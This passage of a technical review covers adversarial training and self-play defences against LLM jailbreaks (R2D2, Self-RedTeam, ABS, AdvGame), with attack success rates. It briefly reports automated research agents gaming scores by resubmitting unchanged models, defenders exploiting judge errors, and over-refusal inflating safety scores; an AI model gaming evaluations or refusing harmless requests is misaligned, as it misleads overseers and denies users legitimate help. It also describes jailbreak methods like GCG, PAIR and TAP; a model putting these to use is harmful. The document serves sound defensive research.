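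Over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests, is an easy way to raise such scores. In the HarmBench team, methods that failed a check for over-refusal closed 80.1% of the headroom, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. In the single-benchmark experiments, one method left a model that complied with only 6% of harmless requests. Checks for usefulness also have to be sensitive. In the main study, the winning methods for all ten failures lowered the instruction-following score, by roughly 10 to 12 points for jailbreaks and four others. They still passed because the check could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

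Higher benchmark scores also seemed to improve safety less near the top of the leaderboard. Chen and colleagues audited four methods for each of two failures, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is safer. For prompt injection, the audit score was 7.8 for a method at the bottom of the leaderboard, 2.5 for one in the middle and 2.1 for the winner. For deception, the scores were 8.1, 5.4 and 5.7. Four methods per failure are too few to tell whether progress had stopped or only slowed, but nothing suggests that moving from the middle to the top made the model safer in the case of deception.

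### R2D2

An older experiment shows that a model can score well against one attack and still be vulnerable to others. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced a benchmark of the same name and a model called R2D2, which they adversarially trained against a single automated attack, GCG. GCG uses the model's gradients to search for text that provokes a chosen response.

GCG took about 20 minutes to build one attack from scratch, so for R2D2, Mazeika and colleagues kept a pool of 180 attack prompts and reused them. At each of 500 training steps, they updated eight of the prompts against the current model, then trained the model to make the harmful responses less likely and a standard refusal more likely. The attack method was fixed but the prompts kept changing, so R2D2 is closer to the PGD training of image classifiers than to training on a fixed list of prompts.

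The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench's 200 standard requests. Zephyr has the same base model as R2D2 but no adversarial training. Llama 2 7B Chat went through several rounds of training against attacks written by people.

| Attack | Zephyr | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (R2D2's training attack) | 90.5% | 0.0% | 34.5% |
| AutoDAN | 97.5% | 10.5% | 0.5% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 83.4% | 5.2% | 0.1% |
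| PAIR | 70.0% | 57.5% | 7.5% |
| TAP | 83.0% | 76.5% | 5.5% |

Training against GCG helped against every attack Mazeika and colleagues tried, sometimes by a lot, but it helped little against PAIR and TAP, in which a second language model writes and revises the attack. A developer who tested only with GCG would have given R2D2 a perfect score and ranked it above Llama 2, although TAP succeeded 14 times as often against R2D2 as against Llama 2. Mazeika and colleagues noticed this and suggested that training may need several diverse attacks.

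*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) later reported that an attack fitted to R2D2 got past its safeguards. Other researchers greatly reduced the computation this kind of training needs. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) replaced the search for attack text with small changes to the model's internal representation of a prompt, and found that the resulting robustness carried over to text attacks. A related method in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) matched or outperformed R2D2's on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the network. Yet Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) report in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that adversarially trained models still fail when someone rewords a request in a way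 the training data did not cover.

### When a fixed target is enough

A fixed set of attacks works well if future attacks come from the same source and attackers choose them without regard to the defender. People who copy jailbreaks from public lists may come close to meeting these conditions. The developer can then hold back some attacks and use them to estimate future harm with ordinary statistics. If 5% of 200 independent attacks succeed, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200), or about 1.5 percentage points. Overfitting can still occur, as it did with image classifiers, but the developer will see it in the results on the held-back attacks.

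Hu and colleagues try to bring the training attacks closer to that source. They use a text generator to produce varied prompts that are likely to lead to harmful responses, and train on those. They prove that

|average loss on real prompts − average loss on generated prompts| ≤ 2Mε

Here M is the largest absolute value the loss can take, and ε measures, from 0 to 1, how far the generator's distribution of prompts is from the real one. With M = 1 and ε = 0.05, the two averages differ by at most 0.1. Models trained this way were considerably more robust than earlier ones. But an attacker who looks for prompts that beat this defender changes the real distribution, and ε may then approach 1. The bound would then approach 2M, which is the most that any two averages of the loss can differ, so it would guarantee nothing.

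Fixed attacks can also be enough if they teach the defender a rule that covers other attacks. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence. It pairs each of 100 harmful requests with a disguised version. During training, the model responds to the disguised request, while a frozen copy of the original model is given the plain request, which it normally refuses. The training moves the model's response toward what the copy would have produced. The model can therefore learn to treat a disguised request like a plain one, whatever the disguise.

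Han and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each finished defender, and tested it on 100 new harmful requests. The studies of automated researchers lack such a test. The defenders trained on their own responses withstood about 99% of the attacks. Those given ordinary fine-tuning on the frozen copy's responses withstood 87% according to the abstract, although the introduction gives 87% as the attacker's success rate. On either reading, the defenders trained on their own responses did much better against an adaptive attacker, even though their training prompts never changed.

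This is the strongest result for fixed attacks, but it has limits. The three defenders had at most about 20 billion parameters, and each attacker was a 7-billion-parameter model trained for a fixed number of rounds. A larger attacker or a longer search might find more successful attacks. The method also depends on the original model refusing the undisguised request, so it cannot correct a model that complies with harmful requests even when they are undisguised.

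### Goodhart's law as an inequality

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize it. For safety benchmarks, the law has an exact form. If every attack in the benchmark belongs to the class that defines worst-case harm and the judge makes no errors, the benchmark score is a lower bound on worst-case harm, as a single attacker's success rate is:

B(d) ≤ W(d)

Call the difference W(d) − B(d) the gap. If training replaces defender d with d′, then

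change in gap = [B(d) − B(d′)] − [W(d) − W(d′)]

The gap between worst-case harm (W) and the benchmark score (B) widens exactly when B falls by more than W. Training on the benchmark rewards any fall in B, whether or not W also falls.

R2D2 is a good example if we take GCG as the benchmark and the 16 attacks that Mazeika and colleagues ran on both Zephyr and R2D2 as the whole class. GCG's success rate fell from 90.5% on Zephyr to 0% on R2D2, while the strongest attack's success rate fell only from 97.5% (AutoDAN) to 76.5% (TAP). The gap between the two rates therefore grew from 7 points to 76.5. R2D2 is safer by both measures, but its benchmark score greatly overstates the improvement. And once B reaches zero, the benchmark cannot guide further training, however large W still is.

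*Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives an example of a classifier with a measured risk of 0 and a true risk of 1, the largest possible gap. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar problem in published defenses for image classifiers. Attacks that search without using gradients reduced the accuracy of several defenses to near zero. Those defenses had made it harder for standard attacks to find inputs that fool the classifier, but had not made the classifier robust.

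A defender's score can improve even when the defender stays the same. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts as cheating, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a better score by chance.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research could produce convincing results with serious errors that nobody detects. Chen and colleagues answer that they test their methods on benchmarks chosen in advance instead of relying on open-ended human judgment. That answer is reasonable for scoring, but people still have to judge which attacks belong in the benchmark. An attack that everyone overlooked would produce the kind of undetected error that the critics describe.

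Held-out benchmarks help because models are not trained directly to score well on them, but they lose this advantage with use. Chen and colleagues used theirs to choose which method to audit, so it was no longer a fully independent test of that method. Publishing a benchmark causes a similar problem. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) notes that the most widely used jailbreak benchmarks release their prompts and graders, and developers can train on both.

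The most direct way to narrow the gap is to find the attack that does the most harm to the current defender, add it to the benchmark, retrain and repeat. The benchmark then changes with the defender, so training is again a game between attacker and defender.

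## One model playing both sides: Self-RedTeam

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents Self-RedTeam, in which a single language model plays both sides of this game. The model gets one set of instructions for attacking and another for defending, and is trained on the outcomes of its games against itself. The paper also proves that if the two roles reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every possible prompt. The final version appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

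### The training loop

Each game starts from a seed prompt. Liu and colleagues drew 26,000 seeds from WildJailbreak, a public collection of prompts for safety training. Half were harmful requests, and half were benign ones worded much like harmful ones. In the attacker role, the model rewrites half of each group, and the other half go to the defender unchanged. The rewriting should make harmful requests harder to recognize and benign requests look suspicious, without changing whether they are actually harmful.

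The model then responds in the defender role. Both roles reason privately before writing, and neither sees the other's reasoning. A judge model, WildGuard, decides whether the prompt was harmful, whether the response was harmful and whether the response was a refusal. The defender gains one amount for a harmless response and loses it for a harmful one. It gains a second amount for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a benign one, and loses it for doing the reverse. The attacker receives the exact opposite. If both amounts are 1, the defender's rewards are:

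| Prompt | Refusal | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Benign | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Two smaller rewards are not part of the zero-sum game. Both roles earn one for following the required format, and the attacker earns the other for preserving the intent of the seed.

The weights stay fixed while the model plays a batch of games. The training algorithm then compares each output's score with the average for its role and makes the above-average outputs more probable. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. In the full method, the same step also trains the model on 30,000 of its own earlier answers to ordinary requests, so that it stays good at conversation. A run takes about two to four hours on four GPUs.

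### The theorem and its proof

The theorem is about a simpler game. The attacker sends a prompt and the defender responds. The defender's reward is −1 for an unsafe response, 0 for a refusal and between 0 and 1 for any other safe response. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's.

Suppose the pair is at equilibrium, but the defender gives an unsafe response to some prompt. If the attacker sent that prompt every time, the defender's reward would be −1. Since the attacker cannot gain by changing strategy at equilibrium, the defender's reward must already be −1. But the defender could raise its reward to 0 by refusing everything, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

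The argument applies to any prompt, including those the equilibrium attacker never sends, so the guarantee is much stronger than a good score against the training attacker. The argument does not establish whether training reaches an equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. In the talk *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, Jaques (2025), one of the paper's senior authors, describes the game more cautiously as "pointing us in the right direction" toward provable safety.

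### Safe on average

The proof treats the defender's response to a prompt as fixed, but language models usually choose their words at random. With random responses, the same argument shows only that the defender's average reward on each prompt is at least 0. If a response is unsafe with probability p, and the safe responses to that prompt earn b on average, then

−p + (1 − p)b ≥ 0, so p ≤ b/(1 + b)

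For example, suppose the value of the game is 0 because some harmful prompts allow nothing better than a refusal. On another prompt, the defender's response is unsafe 30% of the time and otherwise earns 0.5. Its average reward is

0.3 × (−1) + 0.7 × 0.5 = +0.05

An attacker would do slightly worse than at equilibrium by sending this prompt, so it has no reason to send it. As long as no attacker sends it, the defender gains nothing by fixing its response. The pair can therefore be at equilibrium even though the defender responds unsafely to this prompt almost a third of the time.

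The size of this gap depends on the prompt. If no safe response earns more than a refusal, b is 0 and the defender can never respond unsafely. If a safe response can earn the full reward of 1, up to half of the defender's responses can be unsafe. The guarantee is therefore strong for plainly harmful requests and weak for requests that also have a useful safe answer, such as many questions about chemistry or medicine. *MAGIC* uses a stricter kind of equilibrium, called subgame-perfect, in which the defender's response must be the best available for every prompt, including those the attacker never sends.

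Under ideal conditions, the rewards that Liu and colleagues used in the actual training would also close the gap, and so support a stronger theorem than the one they published. In the table above, the best possible reward is 2 for both kinds of prompt. A defender that always responded correctly would earn 2 against any attacker, so the value of that game is 2. At equilibrium, the defender's average reward on every prompt would therefore have to be 2. Since no response can earn more than 2, every response would have to earn exactly 2.

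### What the proof assumes

The ideal conditions include a judge that makes no mistakes, because the theorem counts a response as safe whenever the judge labels it safe. When the judge misses a harmful response, the attacker gets no reward for finding it and the defender gets none for correcting it. Liu and colleagues retrained one model with a different judge, Qwen3Guard. The retrained model did better than the original on eight of eleven safety measures, which suggests that the gains do not come from the quirks of one judge, although both judges could make the same mistakes.

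The proof also requires an attacker that can repeatedly send any prompt it chooses. The trained attacker, however, must rewrite a given seed in a single message and preserve the seed's intent. Liu and colleagues treat such requirements as limits on the class of attackers, so the guarantee covers only attackers within those limits.

The proof also requires the equilibrium to be global, because it relies on the defender making a drastic change, switching to refusing everything. Gradient training makes small changes, so it can stop at a local equilibrium.

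Finally, refusal has to earn a reward of 0, so that the defender always has a safe option without a penalty. If refusing earned −0.2, the guaranteed average would drop to −0.2. A defender that responded unsafely 20% of the time and otherwise earned 0 would meet that guarantee, even on a plainly harmful prompt. Penalizing refusal on every prompt therefore weakens the theorem. The rewards in the table avoid this problem because they penalize refusal only on benign prompts, but the judge then has to classify prompts correctly too.

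Liu and colleagues cite the share of harmless responses, which levels off near 100%, as evidence that training approaches the safe region. But this share is measured only against the current attacker, and such a score can look perfect far from equilibrium, as it did in the game θψ. They don't report a direct test, which would be to freeze the finished defender and train a new attacker against it.

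### Self-play against one-sided training

During self-play, the attacker does well at first, but its success falls as the defender improves. Liu and colleagues compared this with training only one role.

An attacker trained against a frozen defender kept succeeding, but its attacks became repetitive, and it preserved the seed's intent only about 60% of the time. In a sample of 248 attacks, 86.3% used the same tactic, whereas the self-play attacker used its most common tactic 29.8% of the time. Barnett's result about frozen discriminators suggests why the attacks narrowed, since an attacker has no reason to stop repeating its most successful tactic if the defender never adapts.

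A defender trained on static attacks quickly reached nearly perfect training scores. It was better than the self-play defender at choosing when to refuse, but did worse on several benchmarks. The table shows attack success rates for Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. Both training methods include the extra practice on ordinary requests. DAN is a set of jailbreaks collected from users.

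| Model and benchmark | Before training | Static attacks | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, WildJailbreak | 86.4% | 56.6% | 48.9% |
| 7B, HarmBench | 27.8% | 15.9% | 16.1% |
| 7B, DAN | 39.0% | 21.4% | 22.2% |
| 14B, WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| 14B, HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| 14B, DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |

Ranking the two defenders by their training scores would have given the wrong order on WildJailbreak, where self-play has a clear advantage. But WildJailbreak is the benchmark closest to the training data, because the seeds came from the same collection. On HarmBench and DAN, the two methods are about equal for the smaller model. Self-play also produced 50% more training examples, which may explain some of its advantage.

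The practice on ordinary requests explains part of the narrow margin. Without it, the 7B self-play defender allowed 7.6% of HarmBench attacks, compared with 13.2% for the defender trained on static attacks. But its win rate against GPT-4o in a test of general helpfulness fell from 33.4% to 20.7%. With the practice, the win rate was 34.9%, but 16.1% of HarmBench attacks succeeded.

### Fixed and adaptive tests

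The HarmBench figures come from 1,500 ready-made attacks, many of which its developers had originally built against other models. Liu and colleagues also tested three methods that construct new attacks against the model under test. These are the results for the 7B model:

| Attack | Before training | After training | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, ready-made | 27.8% | 16.1% | 42% |
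| AutoDAN | 55.5% | 33.6% | 39% |
| PAIR | 30.5% | 18.5% | 39% |
| X-Teaming | 88% | 80% | 9% |

Training helped almost as much against AutoDAN and PAIR as against the fixed attacks, so the poor result against X-Teaming can't be explained only by its ability to adapt. X-Teaming attacks over several turns of conversation, while Self-RedTeam trains on single messages. X-Teaming also gets ten attack plans for each harmful goal. If one successful plan is enough and the plans succeed independently, the success rate per plan fell from about 19% to 15%, which is proportionally a somewhat larger improvement than the drop in the overall success rate.

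The X-Teaming test used only 50 goals, so the drop from 88% to 80% is only four goals and could be due to chance. The rate also fell from 88% to 62% for the 3B model and from 76% to 66% for the 14B model, which makes a real but uneven benefit more likely.

Self-play on single messages may have a built-in limit. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks in which every message is innocuous and only the whole conversation is harmful. If the same message can complete a harmful conversation or belong to a harmless one, a defender that sees only that message cannot tell which conversation it came from. It can rule out all harm only by always refusing the message, which means refusing harmless users too. Even a perfect equilibrium of the single-message game would not solve this problem.

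None of the three methods trains an attacker against the finished defender. They adapt while searching for an attack, but unlike KataGo's attackers, they don't learn from one search to the next.

The four standard models had relative improvements of 33% to 45%, averaged over the safety benchmarks. Jaques cites a reduction in harm of up to 95% with 5% more refusals. A reduction of about that size appears on harmful requests without a jailbreak, where the attack success rate of an 8B Llama model fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. Such requests already rarely worked, so this result is weak evidence of resistance to determined attackers.

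### Always refusing can be an equilibrium

La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) object in *The Attacker in the Mirror* that the theorem's guarantee also covers a useless defender. In the simplified game, the defender could refuse everything while the attacker sends only prompts on which no response scores higher than a refusal. The defender cannot score above 0 against this attacker, and the attacker cannot push a refusing defender below 0. Neither gains by switching strategies, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

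An ideal defender, which refuses harmful requests and answers all others as helpfully as possible, can be at equilibrium with the same attacker. Reward and exploitability are both 0 in either case, so they can't be used to distinguish the ideal defender from the useless one. In the original GAN game, by contrast, if the networks have unlimited capacity, the only generator possible at equilibrium is the desired one.

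Liu and colleagues anticipated over-refusal and address it mainly with benign seeds. With the rewards in the first table, a defender that always refuses earns 2 on harmful prompts and 0 on benign ones. If half the prompts are benign, it averages 1, while a defender that can tell the two kinds apart averages 2, so always refusing is not a best response. It would not be an equilibrium even if the attacker could choose how many benign prompts to send, because the attacker would send only benign ones and the defender would gain by answering them. The objection is correct about the theorem, but it doesn't apply to the rewards used in training.

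The benign seeds help prevent over-refusal, but they were not enough for the 8B Llama model. Self-play without private reasoning reduced its compliance with WildJailbreak's benign prompts from 98.4% to 52.8%. With private reasoning and the practice on ordinary requests, compliance was 93.6%.

Other researchers have also reported worse results for the 7B model than Liu and colleagues did. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives figures from an earlier paper's tests, and La Malfa and colleagues ran their own tests. XSTest measures how often a model answers harmless requests that sound dangerous.

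| Reported by | HarmBench attack success, before and after | XSTest compliance, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 27.8% → 16.1% | 94.8% → 96.0% |
| La Malfa and colleagues | 23.4% → 15.6% | 91.2% → 88.8% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 18.8% → 16.8% | 95.6% → 82.8% |

The attack success rate after training was nearly the same in all three tests, but the rate before training differed, so the estimated reduction ranges from about a tenth to two fifths. Depending on the test, Self-RedTeam made over-refusal either slightly better or much worse. Different prompts, test settings or model versions could explain these discrepancies.

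A model can score well on safety while refusing many harmless requests, as a comparison with latent adversarial training shows. This method, which perturbs a model's internal representations, cut HarmBench attack success on the Llama model from 25.9% to 2.3%, while Self-RedTeam reduced it only to 13.8%. But it also cut compliance with XSTest's benign prompts from 0.924 to 0.004, compared with 0.948 for Self-RedTeam. On that test the model behaved almost like the always-refuse defender, though it still scored 0.824 on WildJailbreak's benign prompts. On Qwen2.5-7B, the same method reduced XSTest compliance from 0.948 to 0.552. Liu and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, and other settings might have given latent adversarial training a better balance between safety and compliance.

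Liu and Jaques later joined several of their critics as coauthors of *Reflections and Fragments*, which treats safety and usefulness as separate goals. In that paper, La Malfa and colleagues propose to consider only defenders that never allow harm, and to choose among them the one that is most helpful in the worst case. In terms of worst-case harm, the problem is

maximize worst-case helpfulness of d, subject to W(d) = 0

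This rules out the useless solution whenever a better one exists. But a real language model facing unlimited attackers may be able to satisfy W(d) = 0 only by refusing nearly everything.

### Two gradients in one set of weights

In *The Attacker in the Mirror*, La Malfa and colleagues also object to the shared weights, because training the attacker role changes the defender role too. They argue that the two roles' updates conflict, so the model settles into a compromise in which it attacks weakly and defends only against its own weak attacks.

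Let u be the update that would improve the defender's responses, and v the update that would improve the attacker's prompts. With a small step size η, the shared weights move by η(u + v). To a first approximation, each role then improves against a fixed copy of its opponent by

defender's improvement = η(|u|² + u·v)

attacker's improvement = η(|v|² + u·v)

The term u·v, the dot product of the two updates, would be absent if the roles had separate weights. It is positive when the updates point in similar directions, so the roles help each other learn, and negative when they point in opposing directions, so the roles hinder each other. For example, if u and v have the same length and u·v is −|u|²/2, both roles learn at half the speed they would with separate weights.

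La Malfa and colleagues use individual games to argue that a collision is likely. When the defender withstands an attack, training makes that attack less probable, so the model learns to avoid prompts it can already handle. But an attacker with its own weights would also drop attacks that fail. The objection depends on the sign and size of u·v, which this argument does not determine.

The evidence of interference is stronger in Llama. Liu and colleagues sampled 4,527 outputs from the Llama attacker, and 25.27% were refusals to write an attack. The defender's tendency to refuse had apparently carried over into the attacker role. In the Qwen models, the refusal rate was never above 0.11%. A version of Llama with its safety training removed refused in 7.21% of cases, which suggests that the problem depends heavily on the starting model.

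Role-wise normalization compares each role's outputs only with that role's average, which keeps one role's rewards from distorting the other's. Suppose an attack earns +1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails, the defender receives the opposite reward, and 10% of attacks succeed. The attacker's average reward is −0.8 and its standard deviation is 0.6, so after normalization a success counts as +3 and a failure as about −0.33. If the algorithm pooled both roles, the average would be 0 and the standard deviation 1, so a success would count as only +1 and each of the many failures as −1. Separate normalization therefore gives the rare successes more weight. Liu and colleagues found it particularly important for good performance. However, it mainly changes the relative size and noise of the attacker's and defender's updates, so it does not remove the conflict when those updates point in opposing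 directions.

Sharing weights also has advantages. It takes less memory than training two models, and the attacker starts with the defender's blind spots, which Liu and colleagues hope will help the model find and correct them. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) describes another system in which one model plays both roles, and presents training the same parameters on both rewards as a benefit.

### Separate adapters on a frozen model

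La Malfa and colleagues propose Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS) as a remedy. ABS freezes the original model and gives each role its own adapter, a small set of additional weights that training can change. Training the attacker then affects the defender only through the prompts the attacker sends. For the 14B model, an adapter has about 250 million parameters, or 2% of the total.

The table compares attack success rates for ABS and Self-RedTeam in La Malfa and colleagues' tests.

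| Model and benchmark | Before training | Self-RedTeam | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, HarmBench | 24.1% | 15.6% | 8.8% |
| 3B, WildJailbreak | 94.9% | 88.5% | 72.1% |
| 7B, HarmBench | 23.4% | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| 7B, WildJailbreak | 89.7% | 72.6% | 75.6% |
| 14B, HarmBench | 11.9% | 5.6% | 9.3% |
| 14B, WildJailbreak | 84.5% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

ABS is clearly better for the smallest model, and results for the 7B model are mixed. For the 14B model, Self-RedTeam does better on five of the seven measures of harmful responses, and ABS makes the model slightly worse than before training on one of them. ABS preserves reasoning ability better in the smaller models. The 3B model's average accuracy on five reasoning tests fell from 74.5% to 67.1% with Self-RedTeam, but only to 73.8% with ABS.

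La Malfa and colleagues also used cross-play to compare the attackers. They had each method's attacker rewrite 100 harmful requests, then sent the rewritten requests to the other method's defender and to the untrained model. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response gave real, harmful help.

| Attacker | Success against the untrained model | Success against the other method's defender |
|---|---|---|
| ABS, 3B | 35% | 17% |
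| Self-RedTeam, 3B | 18% | 6% |
| ABS, 7B | 24% | 18% |
| Self-RedTeam, 7B | 9% | 6% |

ABS produces much stronger attackers, though in the 3B model some of the difference arises because the Self-RedTeam attacker often did not write a usable prompt. La Malfa and colleagues also conclude that the Self-RedTeam defender is much more permissive, but these results support that only weakly because the two defenders faced different attackers. Even against the untrained model, the ABS attackers were about twice as successful or more. Relative to the untrained model, the Self-RedTeam defenders reduced attack success by 51% and 25%, and the ABS defenders by 67% and 33%. A proper comparison would test both defenders against the same attackers.

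A stronger attacker also did not reliably train a safer defender. In the 7B model, the ABS attacker succeeded more than twice as often as the other attacker against the untrained model, yet the defenders trained with each had the same HarmBench score.

ABS training can be unstable. One 7B run with a larger adapter had a HarmBench attack success rate of 19.4% after 50 steps and 98.4% after 100, while its compliance on XSTest fell from 90.4% to 3.2%. When ABS runs collapse, the model typically produces nonsense, such as a long row of exclamation marks. If this run collapsed in that way, the 98.4% mostly reflects errors by the judge, since nonsense doesn't help anyone do harm. La Malfa and colleagues tested three or four combinations of adapter size and training length for each model and featured one of them in their main comparison, so the choice of checkpoint may have favored ABS.

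The comparison also can't isolate the effect of separating the roles, because ABS both separates them and trains small adapters instead of the full network. The adapters may be why ABS preserves reasoning better. Training one adapter for both roles would show how much of the benefit comes from the separation, but La Malfa and colleagues don't report trying this.

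## Separate attacker and defender models: AdvGame and MAGIC

AdvGame and MAGIC use separate full models for the attacker and the defender, so training one cannot change the other's weights. Separate models also make it easy to give the two roles training objectives that are not exact opposites.

### Gibberish and the zero-sum reward

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) introduced AdvGame. Each game starts from a harmful or harmless seed request. The attacker rewrites the seed twice without changing its meaning, and the defender writes two responses to each version. A judge model then picks the better response in each pair and the better of the two attacks. It compares outputs in pairs because language models are better at choosing between two texts than at scoring a single text reliably. Training with direct preference optimization (DPO)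 makes the preferred outputs more probable, with a penalty for moving away from a frozen reference model.

The judge prefers the defender's more compliant response when the seed is harmless and the better deflection when it is harmful. A deflection engages with the user but offers only safe information. In a zero-sum game, the attacker's reward would reverse these preferences. Paulus and colleagues object that the attacker could then win too easily by provoking gibberish, which is neither a good deflection nor a compliant answer.

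AdvGame's attacker instead tries to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other. It wants compliance when the seed is harmful and deflection when the seed is harmless. Invented scores for three responses to a harmful request show the difference:

| Response | Deflection score | Compliance score | Zero-sum attacker's reward | AdvGame attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good deflection | 9 | 0 | −9 | 0 |
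| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful answer | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The zero-sum attacker gains as much when the defender replies with gibberish as when it gives a harmful answer, while AdvGame's attacker gains nothing from gibberish. Self-RedTeam's rewards probably have a milder form of the problem. Gibberish in reply to a harmful prompt would count as a harmless answer and earn the defender 0 instead of 2, so the attacker would gain half as much as from a harmful answer. Paulus and colleagues do not report training a zero-sum version of AdvGame, so it is unclear how much the change of reward contributed to their results.

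### AdvGame against fixed and adaptive attacks

AdvGame did much better than Self-RedTeam on nearly every test of Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives attack success rates. The PAIR, TAP and GCG attacks adapt to the model under test, and AdvGame's own attacker gets ten tries at each goal.

| Attack | Before training | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, ready-made | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% |
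| WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% |
| DAN | 36.3% | 36.3% | 10.3% |
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |
| AdvGame's attacker | 55.6% | 40.9% | 11.3% |

GCG is the exception. It produces unreadable text, and Paulus and colleagues deliberately trained only against readable prompts. The 11.3% in the last row is the success rate of the attacker that the defender trained with, so it is weak evidence about other attackers. None of the tests used a new attacker trained against the finished defender.

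The Qwen defender stayed useful. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended helpfulness, rose from 55.5% to 61.3%, and its score on a general knowledge test did not change. But its score on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell from 68.1% to 64.5%, and its compliance with WildJailbreak's harmless prompts fell from 100% to 94.4%.

The 8B Llama model had worse results. Compliance with the same harmless prompts fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, and DAN still succeeded 42.0% of the time. Paulus and colleagues think the Llama attacker was too weak to write enough harmless prompts that look suspicious. They had already started the attacker from a version of Llama without safety training, so that it would not refuse as Self-RedTeam's Llama attacker had.

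They also trained both models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several outputs for the same prompt and makes the above-average ones more likely. On Llama, this version had a lower attack success rate than the DPO version on nearly every test, including DAN (0.3%) and GCG (9.4%). But it complied with only 45.6% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, and its Arena-Hard win rate fell from 33.6% to 20.7%.

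### Averaged weights and the trained attacker

To find out what made AdvGame work, Paulus and colleagues changed one part at a time on Qwen.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 61.3% |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% | 61.8% |
| Judge scores each response separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% | 56.3% |
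| No averaged weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% | 60.6% |

The most important part was a running average of each model's weights. In the full method, the averaged models generate the attacks and responses used for training and are also its final output. Without the averages, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak was almost six times as high.

The GRPO version of AdvGame provides evidence that the players were not circling as they did in the two-parameter game θψ, where averaging helped because opposite swings canceled out. When Paulus and colleagues used averaged models to write the GRPO version's training data, its HarmBench attack success rate rose from 14.9% to 33.6%, and its DAN rate from 31.7% to 63.7%. DPO can train on text from a slightly different model, whereas GRPO seems to need the current model's own outputs. Averaging may therefore have made DPO's training data steadier without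 damping any rotation between the players. Removing the average while holding the attacker fixed would help separate these explanations, but the paper does not include that test.

Training the attacker mattered less. With an attacker that never learned to jailbreak, the HarmBench result was almost the same, but the WildJailbreak result was worse. The WildJailbreak difference could be partly chance, because the paper doesn't report how much results varied across repeated runs. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran each version of a similar system three times, and the standard deviation on WildJailbreak ranged from 5 to 17 percentage points.

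In the learning curves, both models received higher validation rewards with the judge that scored responses separately, even though the resulting defender was less safe. Rewards were also higher with a smaller judge, which Paulus and colleagues take as a sign that the models were exploiting its mistakes.

### A best defender that does not depend on the attacker

Paulus and colleagues argue that their game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. The argument treats each model as a free table, with a separate probability for every possible response to every prompt. For each prompt, the defender chooses its response probabilities π to maximize

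average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the frozen reference model, and β sets the size of the penalty for leaving it. The attacker affects how often a prompt comes up, but not which responses to it are best. The solution is therefore the same whoever attacks:

π_best(response) = π_ref(response) · exp(reward/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Once the defender has this solution, the attacker faces a problem of the same form, so it also has a single best strategy. With free tables, the game is two ordinary optimization problems solved one after the other, so nothing makes the players circle.

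The equilibrium is not necessarily safe. Suppose a safe response earns 1, an unsafe one earns −1, and β is 0.5. The formula multiplies the weight of safe responses by e² and the weight of unsafe ones by e⁻², so the odds of an unsafe response fall by a factor of e⁴, or about 55.

| Unsafe responses from the reference model | Unsafe responses at equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8% |
| 90% | 14% |
| 99% | 64% |

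On a prompt that nearly always gets an unsafe response from the reference model, the best defender still responds unsafely most of the time, because the game penalizes it for moving too far from the reference. Self-RedTeam's theorem avoids this outcome only because its simplified game has no such penalty.

AdvGame sets β to 0.1, but its rewards are implicit. If the judge prefers a safe response to an unsafe one with probability P, the odds of an unsafe response fall by a factor of (P/(1 − P))^(1/β). When P is 0.9, that factor is about 3.5 billion, and the penalty hardly matters. When P is 0.6, the factor is 58, about the same as in the table. The amount of harm left at equilibrium therefore depends on how reliable the judge is on the hardest prompts.

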